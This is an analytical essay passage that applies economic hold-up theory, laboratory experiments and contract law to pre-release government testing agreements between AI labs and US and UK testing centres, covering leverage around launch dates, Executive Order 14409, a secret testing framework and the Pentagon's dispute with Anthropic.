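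Gaps in the agreement also favor one side or the other. Grossman and Hart define ownership as the right to make every decision about an asset that the contract hasn't assigned to someone else. If a contract for printing a book doesn't mention a second print run, the owner of the press decides whether to have one. A lab owns its model, so if the agreement doesn't cover a request for another week of access, the lab decides. The testers control their own time and their draft report, so they are in the stronger position on publication if nothing in the agreement or the law restricts it.

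In Grossman and Hart's model, a contract that fixed the later decisions would remove the problem even if nobody could verify the investments, provided each side's investment benefited only itself. This would support settling every access term in advance if testing met that condition, but work that uncovers weaknesses in a lab's safeguards mostly benefits the lab. A government guaranteed three weeks of access might therefore still put too little effort into that work.

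### The lab's exposure before a launch

The lab becomes vulnerable to hold-up once it has fixed a launch date. Suppose each day of delay costs it 5, in units much larger than the government's $10,000. The testers say they will need another 20 days unless the lab lets them publish their full report. Waiting would cost the lab 100, so it is better off accepting any demand that costs it less. If it thinks the testers are only 30% likely to take the 20 days, the limit falls to 30.

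The testers may have no unusual skills or equipment in this case. Their power comes from temporal specificity, which Scott Masten, James Meehan and Edward Snyder examined in *The Costs of Organization* (1991), a study of naval shipbuilding. Shipbuilders do much of their work in a fixed order, so one late job can idle everyone after it. Many firms may be able to do that job, but a shipyard cannot bring in another firm at a few days' notice.

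The study compared components and tasks that a large shipbuilder handled itself with those it gave to subcontractors, taking into account how specialised each was and how much its scheduling mattered. The shipbuilder was more likely to keep work in-house when timing was important, as the theory predicts for a firm that fears depending on a subcontractor at a critical moment. However, urgent jobs may simply be easier to coordinate under one management, and the finding does not measure how much subcontractors could have extracted.

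A lab can't bring a government test in-house, because part of the test's value is that an outsider runs it. But the agreements are voluntary, so the lab can launch before the test is finished. Suppose that by doing so it would lose 30 units of value, through lost goodwill and awkward questions from customers. Then it would never concede more than 30 units to avoid a delay, however long. Testers can therefore extract no more than the lab would lose by waiting or by launching without the finished test, whichever is smaller.

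Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, worries that a government could take away the second option. Writing for the James Madison Institute, a think tank, he opposes a reported White House plan to review models before release. His reasoning is close to the theory of hold-up. If official approval is all a lab still needs to earn its revenue, an administration can extract concessions. He expects the administration to start with reasonable demands, such as proof that a model won't help build cyberweapons, and later to ask the lab why it disagrees with federal policy. He points to China, where registration rules for AI services turned into a licensing system. He recommends the voluntary testing that CAISI already does instead.

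In the example, a mandatory review would remove the lab's option of launching early at a cost of 30 and leave it facing the full 100. Loesel is right about that difference, but he assumes that a lab is free in practice to refuse under the voluntary system. A lab that expects to lose government contracts or export permission if it launches early may put the cost of an unfinished test at 80 or 90. Voluntary testing then gives the government almost as much leverage as a mandatory review.

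The lab's largest exposure from testing itself is probably to delay, and it lasts a few weeks for each model. A leak of the secrets a lab has shared could do more damage, but testers can hardly threaten one, because it might be illegal and every other lab would hear of it. Delay is much easier to use as leverage. Testers who find something worrying do need longer, so a lab cannot tell whether they are bargaining or doing their job.

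A lab that has little else at stake with the government can escape a testing delay by launching anyway. A lab's greatest exposure is therefore to the government's other powers, and the launch date determines when pressure from them works best. A lab deciding whether to sign should worry more about who else in government can influence the testers than about the length of the testing window.

Delays can hurt the testers as well. A lab can take away much of a test's value, without refusing anything, by delivering its model ten days late. The results may arrive after launch, too late to affect the decision to launch, and specialists booked for three weeks may be unavailable in the fourth.

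Bargaining power shifts between the lab and the government during a single test. Neither side has much to lose when they sign. After the government has built its tailored tests and before the model arrives, the lab can press for narrower terms. Once the testers have the model and the launch date is near, the government can press the lab. After the launch, the lab no longer fears delay, while the government may still want permission to publish or continued access for follow-up work. Someone judging an agreement should work out how much each side could extract at each stage, because an average over the whole period would hide the few weeks when the risk is greatest.

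### Which threats to believe

A threat is credible if the party making it would still want to carry it out after the other side refused. So it matters how much carrying it out would harm the party making it, as well as the target.

| Threat | What the target loses | What carrying it out costs | When to believe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **By the lab** | | | |
| Give less time, fewer logs or a more restricted model | Reliable results | Very little | Nearly always |
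| End the agreement | Access to one developer's unreleased models | The testers' findings, a claim to outside testing, and goodwill | When the lab has other testers and little other business with the government |
| **By the government** | | | |
| Take longer | The cost of delay or of launching early, whichever is smaller | Staff time, and the risk that the lab launches anyway | When the testers have an unresolved finding, or the lab cannot afford to launch without them |
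| Publish an unfavourable report | Sales and reputation | Worse access next time, perhaps from several labs | When the agreement allows it and the finding is serious |
| Use purchasing or regulation | Possibly more than all the rest | Legal and political trouble | When the officials who hold those powers support the testers |

The most damaging threats generally have the worst consequences for whoever carries them out. A lab that ended the agreement would attract attention and have to explain itself. Small cuts in access are a more likely problem. They have almost no downside for the lab, and the government may not recognise them as pressure.

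The split also depends on whether the investor's threat to leave is credible. The formula adds the investor's outside option to its share, even if the investor would never use that option. In the first example, the lab might object that the government would not abandon tests worth 24 for an alternative worth 4. If the lab is right, the two sides have no reason to take the 4 into account, and they would split the 24 equally, giving the government 12 instead of 14.

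Under this way of bargaining, raising the value of the government's alternative from 4 to 10 would not help it either, because it would still prefer 12 with the lab to 10 without it. The alternative improves the government's terms only when it is worth more than 12, and the government recovers its costs only when the alternative is worth 16. Bargaining could follow either pattern, so a cautious government should not count on an alternative to protect it unless the alternative is good enough that the government would really use it.

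### What rivalry among labs changes

Competition among AI labs protects a government less well than competition among suppliers protects an ordinary buyer. A supplier that asks for too much loses the order to a competitor. But testing one lab's model is no substitute for testing another's, so a lab can restrict access without a competitor taking its place.

Labs do compete for other things a testing centre can offer. A small team may only have time to test two models in a month, and could give priority to the labs that offer it the best access terms. A lab also won't want to be the only large developer without government testing. This gives the government some leverage as long as the other labs keep participating. If one lab leaves and suffers no harm, the others will see that they could do the same.

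Rivalry also increases a lab's losses from delay. If a competitor plans to launch in the same week, the lab's loss might rise from 5 a day to 10, and a threat of a 20-day delay would then be worth up to 200, provided the lab cannot launch early. Delaying every lab by the same amount would harm each of them less, because none would fall behind the others. Testers can therefore harm a lab most by delaying only that lab, so a lab has good reason to care how long its competitors' tests take.

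Precedent makes both sides less willing to make concessions. Suppose a government with five testing partners loses 2 units of value by letting one of them shorten its tests. If the other four find out and ask for the same, granting it to all five loses the government 10. The government may then refuse a request that it would have granted if it had only one partner. A lab that lets American testers publish in full can also expect Britain to ask for the same right. Each side can point to the risk of setting a precedent to make its refusal believable, but that risk also gives both sides a reason to keep the terms secret, which makes it harder for anyone else to judge whether the arrangement is fair.

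### Do people behave as the theory predicts?

Many people in laboratory experiments take less than they could, although the theory assumes that everyone takes as much as they can. Hackett (1994), in *Is Relational Exchange Possible in the Absence of Reputations and Repeated Contact?*, studied people who invested in a transaction and then, after chance events had changed the situation, negotiated its terms and their shares of the gain. Economists had offered several reasons why people might invest in such a setting, including reputation and the prospect of future business. Bruttel and Eisenkopf (2017) concluded from Hackett's experiment and later ones that these reasons do not fully explain the high investment. They give a major role to social preferences, meaning that people care about others' payoffs as well as their own.

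*Promises, Threats and Fairness* (Ellingsen and Johannesson, 2004) reports a clear test of hold-up. Students at the Stockholm School of Economics played a single round in anonymous pairs. One student could invest 60 kronor, about $8 at the time, to create 100. The partner then proposed how to divide the 100, and the investor could accept or reject the proposal. If the investor rejected it, neither student got any of the 100, and the investor still lost the 60.

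If everyone cared only about money, nobody would invest. An investor would accept any positive offer, so the partner would offer one krona, and the investor would end up 59 kronor worse off. In some versions of the experiment, one of the two could send a written message. The messages were not binding, so in theory they should have made no difference.

| | No messages | Investor could write | Partner could write |
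|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 40 | 33 | 30 |
| Share who invested | 35% | 64% | 53% |
| Average offer to the investor | 48.6 kronor | 63.3 kronor | 70.0 kronor |
| Investor's average profit | −12.9 kronor | −6.4 kronor | +8.8 kronor |

Even without messages, about a third of the students invested. The most common offer was 80 kronor, which repaid the 60 invested and split the remaining 40 equally. Fairness raised investment well above zero, but there were enough low offers that investors lost money on average. With only 14 investors, that loss could be due to chance.

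Messages from the partner raised investors' profits more. Ten investments followed an explicit promise of 70 or 80 kronor, and the partners kept all ten promises. Threats were much less effective. Nine investors warned that they would reject anything below a certain amount. Five of their partners offered less anyway, and four of those five investors accepted the lower offer, including one who had demanded 80 and took 30.

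Ellingsen and Johannesson attribute the difference to a combined dislike of unequal outcomes and of breaking one's word. Both feelings push a partner to keep a fair promise, but they conflict for an investor who has made a threat. An investor who accepts an offer of 50 kronor ends up 10 down while the partner is 50 up, a gap of 60. Rejecting it leaves the investor 60 down and the partner at zero, also a gap of 60, so the investor would give up 50 kronor without making the outcome more equal.

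*Is There a Hold-up Problem?* (Ellingsen and Johannesson, 2004) reports a further experiment with a different kind of bargaining. After the investment, both sides stated what they wanted, and neither could make a final offer. Without communication, few people invested and the two sides often failed to coordinate. Messages from one side helped, though not perfectly, and most of the successful deals were "fair". Investors did at least as well when their partner wrote the message as when they wrote it themselves.

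Demands for fairness can also lead to hold-up. *Hold-up induced by demand for fairness* describes an experiment whose rules gave purely selfish participants no reason to hold each other up. Participants still made the investment less than half the time. The theory behind the experiment is that people who insist on a fair division may demand part of a gain that the investor needs to keep. A testing centre could make the same mistake if it thought a lab's profits entitled the centre to ever more of the lab's time.

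Officials and executives may not treat each other as fairly as these students did. The stakes are vastly different, and an executive who gives something away is giving away shareholders' money. The students also knew that the investment cost 60 and produced 100, which made 80 to 20 an obvious fair split. A lab and a government don't know each other's costs and have no common unit for comparing a week of delay with a week of testing, so each can sincerely believe that it is the generous one.

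Promises may carry over better than fairness in general, but the student who made a promise also had to keep it. Both sides of a testing agreement change personnel; CAISI, for example, has had a run of short-lived directors. A new director may not feel dishonest about breaking a predecessor's promise, and may feel obliged to break it if the minister wants something different.

Fairness probably helps most among the engineers and testers who work together on a model, because they can return favours and know when someone has made an extra effort. A lab engineer might stay late to fix a broken connection because a tester did the same last time. But neither of them decides how long the test will last or whether the report comes out. Before a government spends anything on tailored tests, it should ask for a specific promise about those decisions from the person who will control access when the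 model is ready.

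## Checking what the agreements say and what can be enforced

Anyone who invests in reliance on a promise should find out whether a court would enforce it. That depends on what kind of document the parties signed, what it says, and whether the promise came from a company or a government. Governments have published few of their testing agreements, so outsiders must infer the terms from announcements, an executive order and press reports.

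### Three legal forms

A *memorandum of understanding* records what two parties intend to do. Parties often choose this form because they do not want to be bound, but a court may treat a memorandum as a contract if it meets the requirements for one. To bind the US government, an agreement generally needs an intention to be bound, something of value from each side, reasonably definite terms, and a signature from an official with authority to commit the government. NIST wrote that the 2024 memoranda established a "framework" for access to major new models. If the texts are as loose as that word, they would probably not show an intention to be bound or contain definite enough terms.

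Section 3710a of Title 15 of the U.S. Code lets a federal laboratory do research with a company under a *cooperative research and development agreement*, or CRADA. The government can contribute staff, services and equipment, but not money. The company can contribute money, which the laboratory can use to hire people who do not count towards the agency's staffing limit. That would be attractive to the American testing centre, which is short of staff, but an AI lab that paid testers' salaries could threaten to stop paying them.

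The confidentiality rules treat information from the company differently from information produced by the research. The government may not disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information it obtains from the company. If the research produces information that would have been confidential if it had come from the company, the government laboratory's director can choose to protect it for up to five years, including from freedom-of-information requests. Suppose an AI lab gives testers a confidential description of its safeguards, and the testers find a way around them. The law protects the description automatically, but it protects the workaround only if the director decides to. A lab that wants such findings protected should get the director's decision in writing before it hands over the model.

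These rules can be enforced in court to some extent. In *Spectrum Sciences & Software v. United States* (2008), the Court of Federal Claims found that the Air Force had broken a CRADA by disclosing a company's proprietary information. But section 3710a does not specify whether passing a secret to another federal agency counts as disclosure, and it does not limit any agency's existing powers.

The head of an agency can reserve 30 days to reject a CRADA or demand changes after the federal laboratory's director presents it. An AI lab that starts building a classified deployment during that period is spending money before the terms are final.

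In a *procurement contract*, the government buys something. Federal purchasing rules supply many of the terms, including a procedure for disputes. A government could use such a contract to buy access to a model or the time of a lab's engineers. It would then owe the lab money, and a court can enforce a debt far more easily than a promise to cooperate.

### Which form each arrangement takes

NIST named the legal form of the 2024 agreements but not of those it announced in May 2026. NIST's *Announcement* describes a CRADA between the American centre and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for secure computation. The centre may also have used CRADAs with some of the labs, but it has not said so.

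A more recent document has no legal force. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes a voluntary accord that the president signed on 29 September with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. The companies agreed to strengthen their internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a board committee review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". These steps concern a company's own auditors, so they do not settle how long government testers have access to a model or what they may publish.

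| Arrangement | Form | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| American centre with Anthropic and OpenAI, 2024, since renegotiated | Memoranda of understanding | Announcements |
| American centre with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | Not stated | Announcement |
| American centre with OpenMined | CRADA | Announcement |
| White House testing framework, August 2026 | Voluntary framework under an executive order | The order, but not the framework |
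| White House accord, September 2026 | Signed statement of voluntary steps | The text |
| British government with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere | Memoranda of understanding | General commitments, but not detailed testing terms |
| UK AISI with Google DeepMind | Research partnership | General description, but not detailed testing terms |

None of these agreements is known to be a procurement contract. The Pentagon buys AI services from some of the same companies, but a contract to use a finished model gives no right to test the next one.

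### What Executive Order 14409 says

The fullest official text on American pre-release testing is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 June. Much of it concerns the security of government computers. Section 3, on frontier models, gave several agencies 60 days to set up a benchmark and a voluntary framework.

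The benchmark is a classified process for measuring how good a model is at hacking. The agencies also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) pointed out that this gives the final decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST.

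Under the framework, a developer can ask whether an unfinished model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose "trusted partners" who will receive it early. The order provides for government access up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to *other trusted partners*. News reports usually describe this as 30 days before release, but the public launch may come later than the release to partners. The order sets no limit on the time between the two, so a lab could schedule its public launch for day 31 and leave no time for the partners.

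"Up to 30 days" also sets a maximum but no minimum. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in industry wanted 14. The limit helps a lab resist a demand for six more weeks, but it doesn't help testers if a lab offers them only three days.

Some critics doubt that the system is as voluntary as the order says. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's assessments and may never learn the results. It quoted Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute objecting that a company can neither see nor contest the benchmark behind the label. He is right about the order's text, but his objection applies mainly to models that are already public or that the lab has chosen to submit, because the NSA can hardly test an unreleased model that the lab has not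 handed over.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created such a system without a statute anyway. But *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, noted that the benchmark is exactly what a mandatory system would need.

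The disclaimer limits only what section 3 authorises. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including export controls, so a lab cannot read the order as a promise that the government will not interfere with its launch. Reddy wrote in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that within weeks the government had shaped the release terms of two of the most powerful models.

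Under Section 5, the order also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States. If officials kept a model for 45 days or passed it to an agency the lab had not expected, the lab could not sue them for breaking the order and would need to rely on a contract or a statute instead.

### The secret framework

The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, and officials briefed companies on it three days later. People familiar with the plans told Semafor that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the framework's details before the briefing, though the labs may have seen drafts.

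Most of what outsiders know about the contents comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase. Its scope could be broader than that of the order, whose threshold depends only on hacking ability. For example, a model that is mediocre at hacking but very good at biology might fall under the framework but not the order.

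The reported security terms are more specific. The government would store the models in high-security environments, limit which employees can use them, and keep detailed logs of who uses them. These terms address a lab's fear of leaks. But Axios also reported that officials from various parts of the administration will conduct the review, with no single office in charge. If several of them can each delay it, the lab is like the chef in Hart and Moore's example, who needed two people's consent.

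Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the one they will release. This makes the results more relevant to the public, but it also moves testing closer to the launch date, when delay harms the lab most.

The White House has chosen to keep the framework secret. The order requires it to classify the benchmarking process, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the threshold is classified too. The order does not classify the framework or require its publication, and an official told Axios that the White House did not have to broadcast the framework just because it was unclassified. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies can see the details and that it was unclear whether foreign governments could be trusted partners. UK AISI may therefore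 have to plan its tests without knowing whether American rules allow a lab to share the model.

The non-profit Protect Democracy has sued to get the text, as Hale (2026) reported in early September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The government soon released 132 pages but blacked out nearly everything of substance, as Marcus (2026) found in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. By November the administration had declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the non-profit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

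This secrecy affects companies as well as the public. Semafor noted that companies left out of the briefing might have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms. Even a participating lab may not be able to check whether a competitor got a shorter test.

### Ten terms to look for

A drafter can use the checklist below to review an agreement. "Public" means an official text or announcement covers the point at least in part, "reported" means only the press has described it, and "unknown" means outsiders have no reliable information. The parties may have settled some of the unknown points in private. The last column shows who benefits if the agreement doesn't cover the point.

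| Term | American centre's agreements with labs | Order and August framework | Who benefits from a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Public in part: major new models, often with reduced safeguards | Reported: close to the released version | The lab, which chooses what to send |
| Start date | Public in part: before release, with no date | Public in part: up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | The lab, which can deliver late |
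| Length of test | Unknown | Public in part: a 30-day maximum | The lab early on, the testers just before launch |
| Logs | Unknown | Reported: records of who uses the model | The lab, which controls the model's own records |
| Use of findings | Public in part: voluntary product improvements and informing the government | Public in part: "use" requirements, with no details | The government |
| Publication | Unknown | Unknown | The testers, unless confidentiality law stops them |
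| Sharing with agencies or allies | Public in part for agencies; unknown for allies under the current terms | Reported for agencies; unknown for allies | The government |
| Duration | Unknown | Unknown | Whoever has invested less |
| Exit | Public in part: voluntary, with no known notice period | Public in part: voluntary, with no known notice period | Whoever has invested less |
| Disputes | Unknown | Public in part: the order creates no enforceable rights | Whoever can better afford to wait |

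Some of the public entries are weaker evidence than they appear. NIST says that developers "frequently" reduce or remove safeguards for testers, but this describes past practice and does not show that any developer must continue it.

The word "logs" can also mislead, because labs and testers want different records. A lab wants to know which officials used its model and when, and the framework reportedly gives it those records. Testers want the model's written reasoning and a record of the tools it used. If an agreement promises "detailed logs" without specifying which kind, one side may not get the records it wants.

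There is some evidence of how publication works in practice, but none of what the agreements say about it. In September 2025, NIST referred readers to blog posts by OpenAI and Anthropic for the security improvements that came out of testing by the American and British centres. The labs may have had a right to announce these improvements themselves, or everyone involved may have found it convenient. The difference would matter if a lab did not want to publish a finding.

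The arrangements for sharing with allies have become less clear. In 2024 NIST planned to advise the labs together with its British partner, but its May 2026 announcement does not mention Britain. A lab that agreed in 2024 to share a model with two allied governments should check whether it still has an agreement with each of them.

### Why a government's promise is harder to enforce

If a company breaks a contract because it has changed its mind, it normally owes the other side the profit that side expected to make. A government has several ways to avoid paying that much.

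Federal procurement contracts normally allow *termination for convenience*, which lets the government cancel when that is in its interest, even if the contractor has done nothing wrong. The contractor can generally recover its costs for the work so far and a reasonable profit on that work, but not the profit it expected on the rest. Courts may intervene if officials acted in bad faith, which is hard to prove.

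Suppose a lab signs a one-year, $10 million contract to make its models available on a classified network. It spends $4 million on preparations, and the government then cancels. The lab may recover most or all of the $4 million, plus some profit on the work. The contract protects the lab much better than a memorandum would, because it covers the sunk cost that would otherwise expose the lab to hold-up. But it doesn't compensate the lab for postponing a launch or for secrets that officials have already seen.

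Another obstacle is the *sovereign acts doctrine*, under which the government is not liable as a contractor when its public and general acts as a lawmaker or regulator interfere with a contract. In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), a buyer bought silk from the army's Ordnance Department, which promised to ship it promptly. The government's railroad administration then stopped carrying silk by freight, and the price fell before the silk arrived. The Supreme Court held that the buyer could not recover his loss because the embargo was a general measure unrelated to his contract.

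*United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996) shows the limits of that defence. In the 1980s, federal regulators encouraged healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising that the buyers could count goodwill, an accounting item, towards their legally required capital. In 1989, Congress passed a law that largely ended this treatment, and regulators seized two of the three banks in the case for having too little capital.

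Economists would recognise this as a large sunk investment followed by a change of terms. The government argued that it could not have promised away Congress's power to change the law. Seven of the nine justices still found it liable, though no single opinion had a majority for all its reasoning. Justice Souter, in the lead opinion, read the contracts as promises to bear the cost if the rules changed, so Congress was free to change the rules but the government had to pay damages. He also rejected the sovereign acts defence, because a substantial effect of the new law was to release the government from its own contracts.

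Collecting damages took a long time. One of the banks, Glendale Federal, won about $909 million at trial, but an appeals court set that award aside. In 2004, 15 years after the law changed, the appeals court upheld a smaller award of about $381 million for what the bank had lost by relying on the promise. A lab whose model will be out of date within a year cannot wait that long.

*Winstar* would help an AI lab only if the lab had a binding contract. Suppose such a contract required the American centre to finish testing by 1 June. If Commerce then restricted exports of all advanced models and delayed the launch, the sovereign acts doctrine would probably protect the government. If Commerce issued an order that affected only this lab and excused the centre from its deadline, *Winstar* would favour the lab. Many real cases would fall between these two, because there are so few frontier labs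 that a rule written in general terms may affect only one or two of them.

Even a lab with a good claim could usually get only money. The Tucker Act lets companies sue the United States for breach of contract, but the Court of Federal Claims generally cannot order the government to finish a test or return to the agreed terms.

English law has a similar problem. In *The Amphitrite* (1921), British officials promised a Swedish shipowner during the First World War that his ship could leave port if it brought an approved cargo, but later refused to let it leave. The court held that the promise did not bind the government, which could not restrict its future freedom to act in matters concerning the welfare of the state. The judge distinguished this from ordinary commercial contracts, which do bind the Crown. Later lawyers have criticised how broadly he put the rule, but a promise about testing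 for national security looks more like the promise to the shipowner than like a commercial contract.

A lab's promises are easier to enforce in principle than a government's, because companies have no sovereign powers to invoke. But if the government has only a memorandum, it is no better placed to sue than the lab is. Even with a contract, it would have trouble proving its loss. If a lab cuts a three-week test to one week, a court can't easily put a price on what the public failed to learn.

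### Were the terms left loose on purpose?

NIST defended the loose terms of the May 2026 agreements by saying that AI changes too quickly for detailed ones. *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes a similar purpose in the executive order. It interprets the order as requiring agencies to "maintain" the benchmark as well as develop it, presumably because frontier models keep advancing.

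The defence has some merit. If the parties had fixed the tests, software and timetable in August 2024, every later change would have needed both signatures, and either side could have demanded something in return for signing. Rigid contracts can therefore cause hold-up too. Klein argued in 1988 that General Motors' long-term contract with Fisher Body, which made its car bodies, let Fisher exploit General Motors when demand changed. Other economists dispute his account of the facts, but the risk he described is real.

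Still, technology explains only some of the gaps. Nobody in 2024 could have known which version of a 2026 model the testers would need, for how long, or which logs would be useful. Sharing may also need some flexibility, since a new hacking ability could make an ally's help urgent. But the parties could still agree how much notice each must give before leaving, who may read a draft report, and who will settle a dispute. Technology doesn't explain the secrecy either. Cooley contrasts the classified benchmark with the EU's AI Act, which publishes its criteria for sorting systems by risk. The good reasons for hiding the questions in a hacking test don't apply to a notice period.

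A better defence is that labs might have refused to sign anything stricter. The governments had no statute to rely on and had announced no payment, so they could not insist on much. A loose agreement with five labs may well be more useful to the public than a strict one with two. That is a good reason for a testing centre to sign a loose agreement, but not a good reason to build tests for one lab's next model relying only on that agreement.

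## Telling hold-up from other kinds of pressure: cases from 2024 to 2026

Loose terms make hold-up possible, but they do not show that it has happened. Between 2024 and 2026, governments and labs repeatedly changed which models they would share, when and with whom, and critics described several of these changes as strong-arming. Some may have been hold-up, while others look like ordinary regulation or officials acting on a real security worry. The difference matters because a contract clause that protects a lab from hold-up may not protect it from a regulator.

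Economists have had the same trouble with their own textbook case, which concerns a carmaker and its supplier.

### General Motors and Fisher Body

In 1919 General Motors (GM) bought 60% of Fisher Body and agreed to buy the bodies for its fully enclosed cars from Fisher for ten years, at Fisher's costs plus 17.6%. The Fisher brothers kept running the company, and for five years a voting trust stopped GM from using its majority to overrule them. In 1926 GM bought the other 40%.

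Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) explained the second purchase as a response to hold-up. Demand for closed cars had grown much faster than expected, and the contract tied GM to Fisher. Because Fisher also earned its 17.6% markup on wages and transport, it could profit by using too much labour and by keeping its plants far from GM's factories. This became the standard account. Organizations and Markets' *Coase and the Myth of Fisher Body* (2006) lists five independently written papers from 2000 that challenged it.

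The economist Ronald Coase was one of those who challenged the hold-up account, concluding in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors* (2000) that there had been no hold-up. He found that nearly all the plants Fisher built from 1922 to 1925 were beside GM's factories. GM's president, Alfred Sloan, had testified about trouble over plants, but Coase thought Sloan meant a disagreement about who should pay for them. Three of the Fisher brothers sat on GM's executive committee by 1924, and Coase found it ludicrous that they would have cheated the company they were helping to run.

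Klein (2000), in *Fisher—General Motors and the Nature of the Firm*, replied that Coase had drawn his conclusion from the wrong years. Klein agreed that 12 of the 14 plants Fisher added from 1919 to 1924 were near GM's. The trouble began in 1925, when GM's output rose 42%, and output rose another 48% in 1926. GM wanted Fisher to make Buick bodies next to the Buick factory in Flint, Michigan, but Fisher kept making them 57 miles away in Detroit, where it also supplied Chrysler. GM bore the extra transport and handling costs, and Fisher could add its 17.6% markup to them. In Klein's view, Fisher was in effect demanding a large payment before it would adjust, and GM paid by buying the remaining shares.

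Freeland (2000, *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration*) attributes the purchase mainly to GM's fear that the brothers would leave, and also to the problem of financing new plants. He argues that the brothers did hold up GM, but only after the merger, when they were its employees and it depended on their specialised knowledge. He also notes that the usual story rests on testimony Sloan gave some 30 years later, and that he found no sign in the documents of a dispute over Fisher's production methods.

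Klein's own paper contains one of the better arguments in Fisher's defence. A plant in Flint would have been useful mainly to GM, and the contract had only four years left, so GM could have held up Fisher when it expired. Klein answers that Fisher could have asked for a longer contract. Still, whether Fisher's refusal to build looks like hold-up or self-defence depends on whether one starts from GM's commitments or from the investment Fisher would have had to sink. *The holdup game* (2020) traces repeated changes in Klein's account across his writings from 1978 to 2008.

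### A test for hold-up

The four conditions for hold-up help to judge whether it could happen, and three questions about the record can help to judge whether it did.

1. Had the party under pressure already sunk something specific to the relationship?
2. Did the other side then change the terms, or refuse an adjustment that both had expected to make?
3. Would the demand have failed if nothing had been sunk?

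In 1925 GM was committed to Fisher until 1929 and had organised its production around Fisher's bodies. Fisher kept to the written terms but would not adapt them. If GM had been free to buy elsewhere, it could have taken the Buick order to another maker of closed bodies, such as Briggs or Murray, and Fisher's refusal would have mattered little. This supports Klein. But if Fisher preferred Detroit only because its other customers were there, it was not demanding anything. Hold-up in 1925 and 1926 is plausible but unproven.

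The last question separates hold-up from regulatory power. A government's power to ban a product comes from the law and doesn't depend on what the maker has spent, though sunk costs make a ban more painful. If the same order would also bind a lab that had never worked with government testers, the testing relationship did not create the power.

Honest security concern is harder to identify because it depends on what officials believe, and a sincere official may still use leverage. Their behaviour gives some clues. Officials worried about a danger should treat similarly dangerous models alike, ask for changes that reduce the danger, and stop pressing the lab once it has passed. If they ask for something unrelated, such as a lower price on another contract, they are probably using the danger as an excuse.

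### Britain's early trouble with access, 2024 and 2025

UK AISI spent its first years trying to get models early enough to test them properly. Six months after the Bletchley Park agreement, it had reported testing only one model before release.

By then the institute had hired staff and begun building tests, expecting labs to cooperate. It is less clear whether any lab changed its terms. The public commitments were general, and a lab that never promised a delivery date does not break a commitment by delivering a model late.

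The trend is also hard to explain as hold-up. The institute had more to lose at the end of 2025 than in early 2024, so labs that were exploiting its investments should have offered it worse terms over time. Instead, it had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025. That count doesn't show how long testers had with each model or how many models they received before release, so labs could have allowed more tests on worse terms. The most likely explanation is that a new institute without legal powers started from a weak position and improved it by doing useful work. This judgment is tentative because the British government declines to discuss which models it receives.

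### The renegotiated American agreements

In the United States, CAISI had renegotiated the terms of its 2024 memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic by May 2026. By then, both labs had presumably sunk staff time into the partnership and shared secrets with CAISI.

It is hard to tell whether the new terms depended on that earlier effort, but a comparison with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which joined in May 2026 and had much less to lose, could help. If these labs accepted the same terms as OpenAI and Anthropic, the two older partners probably did not agree because of their sunk effort. If the older partners got worse terms, hold-up would be a serious possibility.

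Outsiders cannot make the comparison because the texts are not public. Even with the texts, the comparison would be imperfect, because all five labs have other reasons to keep good relations with the government and might all have accepted terms they disliked.

The government's stated reason, a change of policy, was respectable. A critic could fairly complain that the labs had revealed their secrets to the centre and then had to deal with it after its mission changed. That would show that the labs took a risk, but not that officials exploited it.

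### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon made a much more specific demand in a procurement dispute with Anthropic. It wanted the company to drop contract terms that limited the use of its model, Claude, in domestic mass surveillance and in fully autonomous lethal weapons. Anthropic refused, and in February 2026 the Pentagon designated it a "supply chain risk". The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that a federal judge concluded that the designation was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power. The administration continued to defend it in court, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

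The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic looks more like hold-up than most of the testing episodes do. A supplier that adapts its product for classified work has sunk costs it cannot fully recover elsewhere, and here the Pentagon pressed for looser terms. If Anthropic had sunk nothing, it could have declined the work and lost only the sale. The designation went further, because being labelled a security risk can damage a company's business with other customers. The Pentagon could threaten that because it is part of a government. Anthropic refused anyway, so this was at most an attempted hold-up.

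The Pentagon could argue that Anthropic was the one holding it up. If military staff had come to rely on Claude, Anthropic had leverage over them, and a government can reasonably object to a company deciding how it may defend the country. But OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems a day after the clash. Having another supplier made the Pentagon hard to hold up, and it could switch without punishing Anthropic.

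### The export controls of June 2026

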